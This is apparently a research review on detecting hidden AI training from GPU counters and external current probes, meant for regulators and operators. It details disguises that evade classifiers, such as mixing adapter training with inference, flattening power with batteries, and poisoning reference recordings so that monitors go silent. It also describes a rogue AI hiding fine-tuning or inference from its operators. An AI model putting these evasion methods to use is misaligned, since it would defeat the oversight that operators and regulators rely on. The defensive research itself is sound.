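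This is because larger batches bring diminishing returns. In the standard model that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update on a batch of size B makes a fraction B / (B + K) of the greatest possible progress, where K depends on the model and data. A batch of size K makes half of that progress. A batch four times as large makes 80% of it, so the evader processes four times the data for only 1.6 times the progress. Tuning the training settings for the disguise reduced the 93% only to 81%. Whether the measured penalty would be similar for a frontier model is unknown.

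Gargiulo and Kulp point out that adapter training restricts which parameters can change, so the model may not be able to learn everything it would from full fine-tuning. For many small jobs this is little disadvantage, because developers choose adapters anyway to save memory.

**Extra hardware** can make up for the speed a disguise loses. An evader can rent more GPUs, though the larger order appears in billing records. Someone who controls the building can also install batteries or similar storage between the GPUs and the meter. The storage discharges when the GPUs draw a lot of power and recharges when they draw little, so the meter records a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this but expect it not to reduce throughput. The evader would pay for the power electronics, wear and the energy lost in each cycle.

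Data centers have good reasons to smooth their power use, so energy storage isn't proof of a disguised workload. An inspector can still meter the load by putting a second meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, whose charging follows the training cadence. A rogue tenant could not install such storage.

**Delay** is the drawback of disguise that Seferis and Fist rely on most. They assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months and that training usually takes around 100 days. If evading detection stretched training to three years or more, they would consider the threat dealt with, because other developers would have moved ahead by then. The throughput losses above would cause much shorter delays. Even a 69% loss would extend 100 days to less than 11 months.

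A longer job gives the operator more chances to find it. Suppose an undisguised job runs for 10 days and has a 20% chance of detection each day. Its chance of escaping detection is 11%. If a disguise cuts the daily chance of detection to 5% but makes the job take 30 days, the chance of escaping rises only to 21%. This calculation treats each day as independent, which overstates the chance of detection, since a disguise that worked yesterday will probably work today.

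### Why small jobs get off lightly

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that dilution and idle time are "unviable at frontier scale", but they did not measure what their disguises cost. Figures from other studies suggest that disguise would be very expensive at that scale, but perhaps not prohibitive. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million and expected it to rise. If the whole cost rose in proportion to running time, a 69% loss of throughput would add more than $200 million. That price might deter a company, but a government might still pay it.

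The same percentage hardly matters for a small fine-tuning job. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a two-hour job on a server with eight GPUs costs $48. Disguising it raises the cost to about $155 and the running time to six and a half hours. If the evader is using a stolen account, someone else pays the bill.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that a scheme that looks for enormous training runs won't detect the removal of safety training from openly available models, which researchers have done cheaply and easily. They considered this mainly a problem for future models, reasoning that the open models of the time were arguably safe. That argument gets weaker as open models improve.

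Hiding inference takes even less overhead, and the threefold energy argument doesn't apply because inference has no backward pass. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second would add 0.5% to the load of the 10,000-token-per-second server in the earlier example, and could write more than 4 million tokens a day. Slowing it down would matter only if its task were urgent, for instance if it were trying to break into another system before someone shut the agent down. Thousands of such agents would be harder to hide because their combined load would fill whole servers.

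### The comparison with covert mining

Operators already face a similar problem with covert cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari draw this parallel, citing earlier work in which Gangwal and colleagues used hardware performance counters to detect such mining. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their activity, but would earn less as a result.

Mining consists of a huge number of independent guesses, each with the same tiny chance of a reward, so a miner that slows to a tenth of full speed earns about a tenth as much. It can recover the lost income by breaking into ten times as many machines, because the machines don't need to communicate with each other. Separate copies of a rogue AI could spread out in much the same way, but a large training run can't do so as easily because its machines have to exchange updates.

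If monitoring forces a cryptocurrency miner to stay below 10% of a machine's capacity, the miner loses at least 90% of its potential income, even if the operator never finds it. A fine-tuning job under the same limit takes at least ten times as long but still produces the whole model.

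## Classifying jobs from the GPU's own counters

Covert mining also prompted some early research on recognizing jobs from physical measurements. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, cite a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a supercomputer owned by the US National Science Foundation. Between 2015 and 2017, they put one power sensor on a rack of 36 computers and ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. They trained a classifier, which learns from labeled examples, to identify the program from the rack's power draw. At best, 97% of the classifier's identifications were correct and it found 95% of a program's runs, even while other jobs shared the rack. They didn't test the classifier against anyone trying to avoid recognition.

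GPU data followed a few years later, when Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published monitoring logs from an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, partly to help operators find policy violations. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labeled 3,430 of the jobs and invited others to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training, using one minute of seven GPU readings. Their own best accuracy was 93.0%. It fell to 83% when the minute came from the start of the job, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

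Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that classifiers trained on the MIT data identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But Tang and colleagues labeled only training jobs. A classifier built from those labels alone can tell one network from another but can't learn to tell training from inference or from a weather simulation. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise, and Rahman and Tajdari published their tests two months later.

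Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international agreement restricting AI training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the classifier as a way to enforce such limits without restricting simulations, graphics or inference. It therefore detects only training and won't flag a rogue AI that is just running inference.

### Building the classifier

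To build a classifier, someone first has to run many known jobs and record the GPU's counters during each one. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center GPU. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 disguised runs, and 352 were inference. The other 185 were mostly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video and graphics work, and idle GPUs. Ordinary jobs that resemble training are especially useful, because without them the classifier can't learn to tell such jobs from training.

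Rahman and Tajdari read the nine counters described earlier once a second, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. This rate is fast enough to follow memory use or temperature, but slow for power. According to *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which covers tests of 70 GPUs, the built-in power reading can be off by roughly 5% in either direction. On an A100, each reading averages power over only 25 milliseconds, so once-a-second readings cover 2.5% of the time. On an H100, the default reading averages over a full second, which blurs anything shorter. A monitor sampling once a second will usually miss individual optimizer updates and can't follow iterations that repeat every second, so it has to rely on slower patterns.

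**Cut the readings into windows.** The main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds. This produced 26,496 windows.

**Extract features.** A feature is a number that summarizes some aspect of a window. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 of them. The first 117 are 13 standard statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum, for each of the nine counters. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds later:

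r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the reading at second t, m is the window's average, and k is the delay in seconds. r(10) is high for a job that pauses every 10 seconds and near zero for one whose activity has no repeating pattern. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the trend in memory use, and the share of time the GPU sits idle.

**Train.** A random forest of 400 decision trees performed best. A decision tree sorts windows through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the windows and can use only a random selection of features at each test, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest combines their votes into a probability that a window contains training. The operator chooses how high that probability must be to raise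 an alarm, and can change the threshold later without retraining. A regulator might set it low to catch as much as possible, while a cloud provider might set it higher to avoid bothering honest customers.

Neighboring windows share half their readings. If the builder assigns windows to training and testing at random, many test windows will be near copies of training windows, and the score will be too high. Rahman and Tajdari avoid this by keeping all the windows from a run together. They divide the runs into five groups and test on each group in turn, training on the other four. The MIT challenge may not have had this protection. Its 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 recordings because they often used several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues don't mention keeping a job's recordings together when they set aside 20% for testing.

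Simpler methods did worse than the random forest, which was right 98.2% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up the features using fixed weights, was right 89.8% of the time. This suggests that much of the evidence lies in combinations of features. Rahman and Tajdari also examined arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They tested 286 non-training configurations, chosen as difficult cases, on an H100. Of these, 101 fell in the range typical of training, so an operator who flagged every job in that range would have wrongly flagged more than a third of them.

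For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two classifiers. The first uses every feature to determine whether the job is AI. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Otherwise it might learn how much power a particular GPU draws, and an evader could disguise training as inference by matching the levels of a typical inference server.

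### Accuracy on known jobs and new GPUs

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows containing training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The rarer hidden jobs are, the larger the share of its flags that will be false alarms.

Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or longer. An operator could therefore get a first result within seconds of a job's start.

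An operator also needs to know whether a classifier will work on a GPU model that was missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the B200. Training on a single GPU model was much less reliable. Accuracy stayed above 90% when a classifier trained on one data-center GPU was tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-center one.

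These tests varied the hardware more than the programs. The classifier already had recordings of many of the same programs from the other eight GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari instead trained and tested on different programs on the same GPU, accuracy fell as low as 95.1%, on the laptop chip. Those classifiers had much less training data, which may explain part of the drop. Still, operators who borrow a classifier should worry at least as much about unfamiliar programs as about unfamiliar chips, and test it on their own customers' usual jobs before using it.

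### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises against the existing classifier and retrained it with recordings of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier caught before and after retraining. For the last column, they held out each disguise in turn and trained the classifier on ordinary jobs plus the other disguises from that round and earlier ones.

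| Round | Class of disguise | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining, with the disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
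| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Every round produced at least one disguise that the existing classifier often missed. Once a disguise was in the training data, the new classifier caught it 100% of the time. But an operator is unlikely to have recordings of a rogue AI's disguise in advance, so the last column is the one to plan around.

The defender added features as well as examples. After round 3, Rahman and Tajdari added features for total energy use and for how closely power and memory activity rise and fall together. After round 5, they added features describing how memory use settles at the start of a job, along with more recordings of ordinary inference by models of similar size. An operator can collect such recordings from its own permitted jobs, without inventing any disguises.

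The lowest held-out result rose from 59% to 98% over the first four rounds. The classifier may have been learning something general about training, or later disguises may have resembled earlier ones. Disguises that combine old methods are particularly easy to prepare for, because the separate methods are already in the training data.

### Which accuracy figure to use

The study contains several headline figures that answer different questions.

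| Result | What Rahman and Tajdari tested | What they trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | Nearly all runs, ordinary and disguised | Other runs, including runs with the same disguises |
| 97.6% | Ordinary workloads, held out one at a time | All the other ordinary workloads |
| 95.2% | The 18 disguises that don't use knowledge of the classifier, held out one at a time | Ordinary jobs and other disguises |
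| 92.2% | All 20 disguises, held out one at a time | Ordinary jobs and other disguises |
| 43–87% | The two disguises that use knowledge of the classifier, held out one at a time | Ordinary jobs and other disguises |

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as the accuracy on undisguised jobs, but they calculated it over 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include almost all of the disguised ones. They report 100% on new runs of ordinary jobs alone. The 98.2% is best understood as the accuracy on a mixture of ordinary jobs and familiar disguises.

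Later papers have sometimes mixed up these figures. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the average for all 20 held-out disguises, including those that exploit knowledge of the classifier. The correct average is 92.2%, so the classifier missed an average of 7.8% of the disguised training, not 1.8%. Kimpson and colleagues give 98.2% and then the 43–87% range, leaving out both averages. Detection stayed at or above 90% for 15 of the 20 held-out disguises, but a reader of their paper could conclude that any disguise lowers it to 43–87%.

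Even the correct averages can be too optimistic, because they give each disguise equal weight and an evader will try to choose the best one. Held-out detection fell to 59% for low-utilization training, a first-round disguise that requires no knowledge of the classifier. It fell to 43% in the worst case, when an evader who knew the classifier mixed adapter training with inference. An operator who has never recorded disguised jobs of these kinds shouldn't expect 95%.

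A 43% detection rate across windows also doesn't show how many long jobs the classifier would miss entirely. If it flags 43% of the windows in every run, a job lasting several hours will trigger hundreds of flags. But if it flags nearly every window in some runs and almost none in others, runs of the second kind will go undetected however long the operator watches. Operators should therefore test how often their classifier misses entire jobs as well as single windows.

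### Why training on several GPUs was easier to catch

Rahman and Tajdari based the four multi-GPU disguises on two they had already tried on a single GPU. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught the single-GPU versions 52–60% of the time and the multi-GPU versions 72–100% of the time. These results are better evidence than the near-perfect held-out scores, because the multi-GPU disguises were so closely related that holding one out still left a similar one in the training data.

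GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data. In sharded training, they also collect slices of the weights from one another before computing each layer. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to use these exchanges as a clue, although none of their counters measures NVLink traffic directly.

An evader running a job across several GPUs also has more to disguise. Moving activity from one GPU to another may make the first look innocent, but it changes the readings on the second. Pausing the job on one GPU may force the others to wait.

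Rahman and Tajdari call the single-GPU case "much less important". That is reasonable for regulating frontier training, but not for finding a rogue AI's small fine-tuning jobs, which can fit on one GPU. A single B200 has 192 GB of memory, and the earlier example of adapter training on a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 151 GB for the weights and training state. An AI that needs only one such job has no reason to spread it over eight GPUs, which would give the operator more evidence.

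### What the tests leave out

All 1,404 runs took about 65 hours of real time, or less than three minutes each on average. A real fine-tuning job may run for hours and pause occasionally to save its progress or test the model. Startup also takes up a much larger share of a three-minute run than of a three-hour one, and some of the features describe the first 30 seconds of memory use. A monitor that starts partway through a job won't have that information. An operator should therefore include long runs in its own tests and start some recordings mid-job.

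Rahman and Tajdari also note that the set of permitted jobs left out important kinds of work, including multi-user inference servers, data processing and predictive analytics. On a cluster that serves a chatbot, multi-user inference may be almost the only permitted job, so the 3.06% false-alarm rate could be quite wrong there.

All the tests ran on single servers with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The tests used only NVIDIA hardware released since 2020. The results may carry over to AMD or Huawei chips or Google's TPUs, but an operator would need to find equivalent counters and train a new classifier.

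Rahman and Tajdari's test of twenty families of disguise is much broader than those in earlier studies, but all of the disguises work through PyTorch, a standard framework for writing AI programs. They didn't test rewriting the low-level GPU code, which could change the readings in other ways. An AI that programs well might be able to do this.

Only one round involved an evader who knew the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari don't know whether more such rounds would make the classifier generally resistant or whether each new evader would evade it again. They have released their classifier and the code for their workloads so that others can look for weaknesses, but this also lets an evader practice against a detector very similar to one an operator might use, without breaking into anything. Operators can retrain the classifier on their own recordings and keep the result private, though the study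 didn't measure how much protection that would give.

### Three protections for the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. When the suspect controls the host, Rahman and Tajdari require three protections.

**A protected read path** carries the readings from the GPU to the monitor so the suspect's software can't alter them. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading the counters either through a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware (its built-in control software) or through firmware that the hardware checks at startup.

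**Signed readings** protect the data on its way from the GPU to whoever analyzes it. The hardware signs each reading with a secret key that the host can't obtain, so a changed reading no longer matches its signature. Someone could still record the signed readings from a legitimate job and send them again later. To prevent this, the inspector sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the hardware includes it in the signed reply, so an old recording would contain the wrong number.

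In a **verified monitor**, the hardware checks the software before running it. The check must cover both the classifier and the code that calculates its features. Otherwise, someone could leave the readings intact but install a classifier that labels every job as inference.

An operator needs all three. If software can alter a reading before the hardware signs it, the signature certifies a false number. If the monitor is compromised, accurate readings don't help. Even with all three, an evader can still change the job itself, so the detection rates above remain the best this method has achieved against disguises it wasn't trained on.

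### What exists today

NVIDIA GPUs can already do part of what signed readings require. They can produce an attestation report that contains a nonce and is signed with a key on the device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what an inspector can learn from checking such a report, including the GPU model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure startup and debugging are enabled. The list doesn't include power, utilization or memory use, so an inspector can confirm that a GPU is genuine and correctly configured, but not that it was idle at a given time.

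NVIDIA also offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. An open-source program on each host sends GPU readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the service checks the GPUs' signed integrity reports daily or on demand. The checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the service can also monitor the older Hopper generation. Because the readings come from a program on the host, an intruder with full control of that host could falsify the power data and still pass the integrity check by leaving the GPU's firmware untouched.

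Operators can also already read power through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer built into a server for remote maintenance. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes collecting power and performance data from the company's DGX servers this way, usually without relying on the host's operating system. An operator could compare these readings with those from the host and investigate any persistent disagreement. This would help against an intruder who controls only the host, but much less against an AI that runs the management software, because that software uses the same interface to read power and set power limits.

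New hardware could offer stronger protection. Ansari compares three designs for metering computation on the chip. The cheapest adapts existing performance counters, which Ansari considers the weakest option against an adversary because they were designed for debugging. The second spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to block unauthorized computation. The third puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

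Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for cooperative providers in the near term and using the enclosed processor where more assurance is needed. None of the designs is ready for use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers.

Until then, an operator who can't trust the host can measure a GPU's power with a probe that the host can't reach.

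## Measuring a GPU's supply current from outside

A probe clamped around a GPU's power cable sends its readings directly to the probe's owner. Even an intruder who can forge the GPU's built-in counters can change the probe's readings only by changing the current, which means changing the job itself. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the main argument for a probe.

An external probe measures only current, while the GPU's built-in counters cover many quantities. But the probe can take up to millions of readings a second, compared with tens for the counters.

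### How the probe works

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, and so did Kimpson in a later test of the signature check. The coil is a long, thin spiral of wire that an installer can wrap around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, and the changing field produces a voltage in the coil. Kaczmarek, Ozimek and Cal (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers*, give the relationship as

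V = −M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is how fast the current is changing, and M depends on the coil's design and the cable's position inside it. A circuit then adds up the voltage over time to recover the current.

A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, so the coil can't measure it. The probe in both studies responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it can't measure a GPU's average current or total energy use. But a busy chip's current fluctuates constantly, and the fluctuations shrink when the chip does less. Both studies track the size of these fluctuations every 2 milliseconds, producing a curve called the envelope. An event that happens once a second is too slow for the coil to register directly, but it still appears as a dip in the envelope.

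Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that a cable lying off-center in the loop makes the reading less accurate. This error should matter less here than in electricity metering, because both detectors use only the signal's shape, not its overall size.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, describes the forward pass as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as longer and more variable. Several forward-backward pairs may come before each optimizer update. Inference also has high-power and low-power phases, so an inspector can't identify training from high or low power alone.

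The optimizer update stands out because it mostly moves data. According to *FORGE* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, a standard update moves 16 bytes per weight to or from the GPU's memory, because it reads and writes four numbers (the weight, its gradient and two running averages) at 2 bytes each. For a model with 14 billion weights, that comes to 224 GB. An H200, the GPU in both probe studies, can move about 4.8 TB a second, so the update takes at least 47 milliseconds. In the *FORGE* tests, a basic, unoptimized version of the update reached only 24% of the memory's top speed. At that rate, the same update would take almost 200 milliseconds.

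*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), a set of energy measurements of AI models, found that memory operations draw significantly less power than calculations, which explains the dip in the trace during the update.

Finding the dip doesn't require especially fast equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp found almost all the signal below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differed most below 200. When they cut the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, their detector's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

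### Recognizing training from five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200 while it ran seventeen openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They ran each model in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, adapter training (LoRA), and training that processes several batches before each update. They also recorded 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle GPU. They made ten five-second recordings of each model run each way and of each non-AI condition, for a total of 930.

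Their two-stage detector uses random forests with 30 features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the other 8 describe the envelope, such as how regularly it repeats. The detector labeled 97% of recordings correctly when tested on models missing from its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, with no token generation. This makes the test harder in one way, since processing a prompt is much like the forward pass of training. But language-model servers mostly generate tokens, so the 97% result is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy chatbot. Every training recording also contains at least one complete update, so the accuracy on windows between updates is unknown.

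Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all seventeen models. The table shows how often the detector recognized training, first after learning only from ordinary jobs and then after also learning from the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the loss of training speed compared with full fine-tuning, for the four models where they report it.

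| Type of job | Caught by detector trained on ordinary jobs | Caught with this disguise held out | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94–100% | 100% | None |
| Splitting up the update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing adapter training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
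| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

Of these disguises, only mixing adapter training with inference still worked well against a detector trained on the other three. Undisguised adapter training runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so an evader who would have used an adapter anyway loses more of the available speed than the 34–69% the table suggests.

The detector does worse when its training data lacks the disguise than when it lacks the model. When Gargiulo and Kulp trained it on all four disguises but left out the model being tested, it caught 86–100% of the mixed adapter training, even without the added rule.

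### A rule for brief updates

To catch updates that last only about 50 milliseconds, the added rule looks for the single deepest dip in the recording:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) / (median of the envelope)

A steady signal has a depth near 0, and complete silence would have a depth of 1. The disguised adapter recordings typically reached 0.68. A paused GPU also produces a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal inside the dip to lie below 10,000 cycles per second. This excludes a paused GPU because its remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

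Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth using only ordinary jobs, choosing a value that added no false alarms on those recordings. When they chose the depth from some recordings and tested it on others, it added false alarms. They also designed the rule for the disguise that had evaded their detector. The 98% result is therefore weaker evidence than the 99–100% results for the other disguises, which the detector caught without a special rule.

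They suggest that the probe's speed makes evasion much harder than it was against built-in counters, where Rahman and Tajdari's worst result was 43%. That may be true, but the evader in that 43% result knew how the classifier worked, and nobody has yet tested a probe-based detector against an evader who knows as much about it.

### Looking for forbidden work or checking declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector learns to recognize AI training from recorded examples. Scher and Thiergart call this the default approach and describe two weaknesses. The inspector usually has to record the examples on its own chips, while the suspect may use different chips, models and software. A suspect who can run any code may also find a disguise that the examples don't cover.

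The signature check is a proposed alternative. Inspectors need temporary access to the code to confirm that the hardware is doing permitted work while they record its signal. Afterward, they need only the signal. A disguised job then has to resemble one of a few specific permitted jobs, which is harder than not resembling training.

| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of forbidden work | Needs them, preferably with disguises | Needs them only for testing |
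| Permitted work | Needs a representative sample | Needs every declared job |
| Source of the recordings | Usually the inspector's own chips | The monitored chips |
| Meaning of an alarm | The job resembles training | The job doesn't match the declaration |
| Main weakness | Unfamiliar disguises, chips or permitted jobs | Incomplete or contaminated recordings |

The temporary access is a serious intrusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limits on contacting their home country. They would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of job. They wouldn't need to see sensitive prompts, though, because a model should produce much the same signal whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity.

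Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead run the declared jobs on similar hardware they control. This would make the recordings harder to corrupt, but the signatures would then have to carry over from one machine to another.

### Kimpson's test of the signature check

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check using an external sensor, so he ran one on an H200 with a single small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was generating tokens, processing prompts and sitting idle. He also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work and five classes of disguise, including alternating training with inference, running both at once, and changing the timing of training. The 62 runs lasted 23.4 hours.

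The check's reference consists of two sets of recordings of declared work. It uses the **fitting recordings** to model what declared work looks like, and the **threshold recordings** to set how unusual a signal must be before the check flags it.

Kimpson used an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. Each of its 500 trees divides the fitting recordings at random until it has separated the windows from one another. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to separate, so it gets a higher score:

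score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of divisions needed to isolate the window, and c is the number expected for typical data. A window that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and a very unusual one scores close to 1. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in the threshold recordings exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of the last five windows, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

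For every class of disguise, the check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second training windows that contained a complete optimizer update, without having learned from any of the disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 short training episodes among periods of inference and scored the 188 that the recording didn't cut short. The monitor detected all 188, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. Forty-seven began while an alarm was already on. Among those that triggered a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. The monitor still detected every episode when Kimpson tightened or loosened the threshold or the alarm rule.

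The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated tokens for only 0.475 hours and didn't process any declared prompts on the test day. When no alarms occur in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/T per hour, because a higher rate would produce at least one alarm more than 95% of the time. For token generation the limit is 3/0.475, or 6.3 an hour, so the experiment can't rule out a false alarm about every ten minutes on a busy server. An operator should record at least several days of normal work before estimating how many alarms its staff will have to investigate.

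The gap between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The hidden job most similar to declared work never scored below 0.658, close to the 0.629 threshold. Kimpson estimated that a different sample from the recordings used to set the threshold could have put it as high as 0.641. Accepting more kinds of declared work could close the gap.

An alarm from this monitor doesn't show that anyone trained a model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded the updates.

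### How a classifier did on the same recordings

Kimpson also trained a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design on recordings from the same GPU. It too found all 188 episodes. It detected every window of the other disguises except those with altered timing, for which its lowest detection rate was 76%. During the half hour of token generation, it raised three false alarms and the signature check raised none, but half an hour is too short to conclude much from the difference.

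Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were much less reliable on Kimpson's. One trained on their disguised jobs caught all three runs in which training ran alongside inference, but it also labeled all the prompt processing as training. Another, trained only on ordinary jobs, mislabeled 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one of the three runs completely. Neither mislabeled any token generation.

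Differences in equipment may explain some of this. When Kimpson tried to reproduce Gargiulo and Kulp's result on their own recordings, the accuracy was 91%, compared with their 97%. Still, an operator could not have predicted from either classifier which of these failures to expect.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

A faulty reference can make the signature check useless even when the probe works perfectly. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which cause alarms on declared work, from silent ones, in which the monitor misses hidden training without raising extra alarms.

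**A declared job is missing from both sets of recordings.** This can happen without cheating, for instance if an inspector records a server generating text but forgets to record it idle. When Kimpson used only recordings of token generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. The inspector will quickly notice such a persistent alarm and can add the missing job.

If a declared job is in the threshold recordings but not the fitting recordings, it looks unusual because the forest wasn't fitted on it, and the threshold rises to accommodate it. Hidden training then falls below the threshold too. When Kimpson left idle time out of the fitting recordings but kept it in the threshold recordings, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786 and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It raised no alarms on declared work, even on prompt processing, which was missing from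 both sets. The raised threshold can therefore also hide the false alarms that would otherwise show that a job is missing from both sets.

If someone trains a model during the recordings used to set the threshold, this also raises the threshold. The monitor may then miss training that closely resembles declared work while still flagging ordinary training.

**If someone trains a model during the fitting recordings**, the forest learns to classify training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor fitted on recordings contaminated with full fine-tuning missed a later full fine-tuning run entirely but still flagged all adapter training.

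Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead inspections, in which inspectors compare a weapon with a template and the hardest part is proving the template authentic. A classifier trained elsewhere might help screen the recordings for training, but the one that detected all three side-by-side runs would also have rejected every legitimate recording of prompt processing.

The table shows how an inspector can test for each fault. Running a job known to be training is called a positive control.

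| Fault | Check that exposes it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared job missing from both sets | Running every declared job and looking for alarms | Positive control with ordinary training |
| Declared job only in the threshold recordings | Positive control with ordinary training (the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of windows, a working one 100%) | Running the declared jobs |
| Training in the threshold recordings | Positive control with training that closely resembles declared work | Positive control with ordinary training, or running the declared jobs |
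| Training in the fitting recordings | Positive controls with several kinds of training | Positive control with only one kind, or running the declared jobs |

No single check covers all four faults. A monitor that has raised no alarms for weeks may be working well or may be unable to detect anything. The inspector should run the controls before relying on the monitor and again after every change to the reference.

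Good recording practice can prevent most of these problems. An inspector should watch both sets of recordings being made, under conditions where the operator cannot train. A written list of jobs is enough to check that everything in the threshold recordings also appears in the fitting recordings. An operator worried about a rogue AI could record each GPU before connecting it to the cluster, using software installed from a trusted copy.

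The recordings should also cover several days. A reference Kimpson built from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days. The full reference, built from several sessions, flagged only 0.6% on the test day.

### From one GPU to a data center

Both studies used a single H200, so they don't show whether a detector trained on one GPU works on another. Rahman and Tajdari transferred a classifier between GPU models, which is encouraging, but they used built-in counters. Kimpson's language model was also tiny by current standards. A provider serving dozens of models would have to record many more signatures, and nobody has measured how much that would weaken the check.

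Neither study tested its detector against an opponent who could adjust a disguise after seeing the results. Kimpson's study also left out adapter training mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's detector. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might compress a job so that it finishes sooner but produces the same signature, then use the time saved for something else. They don't know whether this is feasible and recommend testing it. Inspectors should also retest their detectors whenever developers adopt new training methods, since a different way of updating the weights could change the signal.

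The measuring equipment can also affect the results. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to block frequencies too high for it to measure correctly, so those frequencies could appear as false low-frequency signals. The effect was negligible during training, but on an idle GPU the false signal could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Because idle recordings helped set the threshold, a different recorder might have produced a different threshold.

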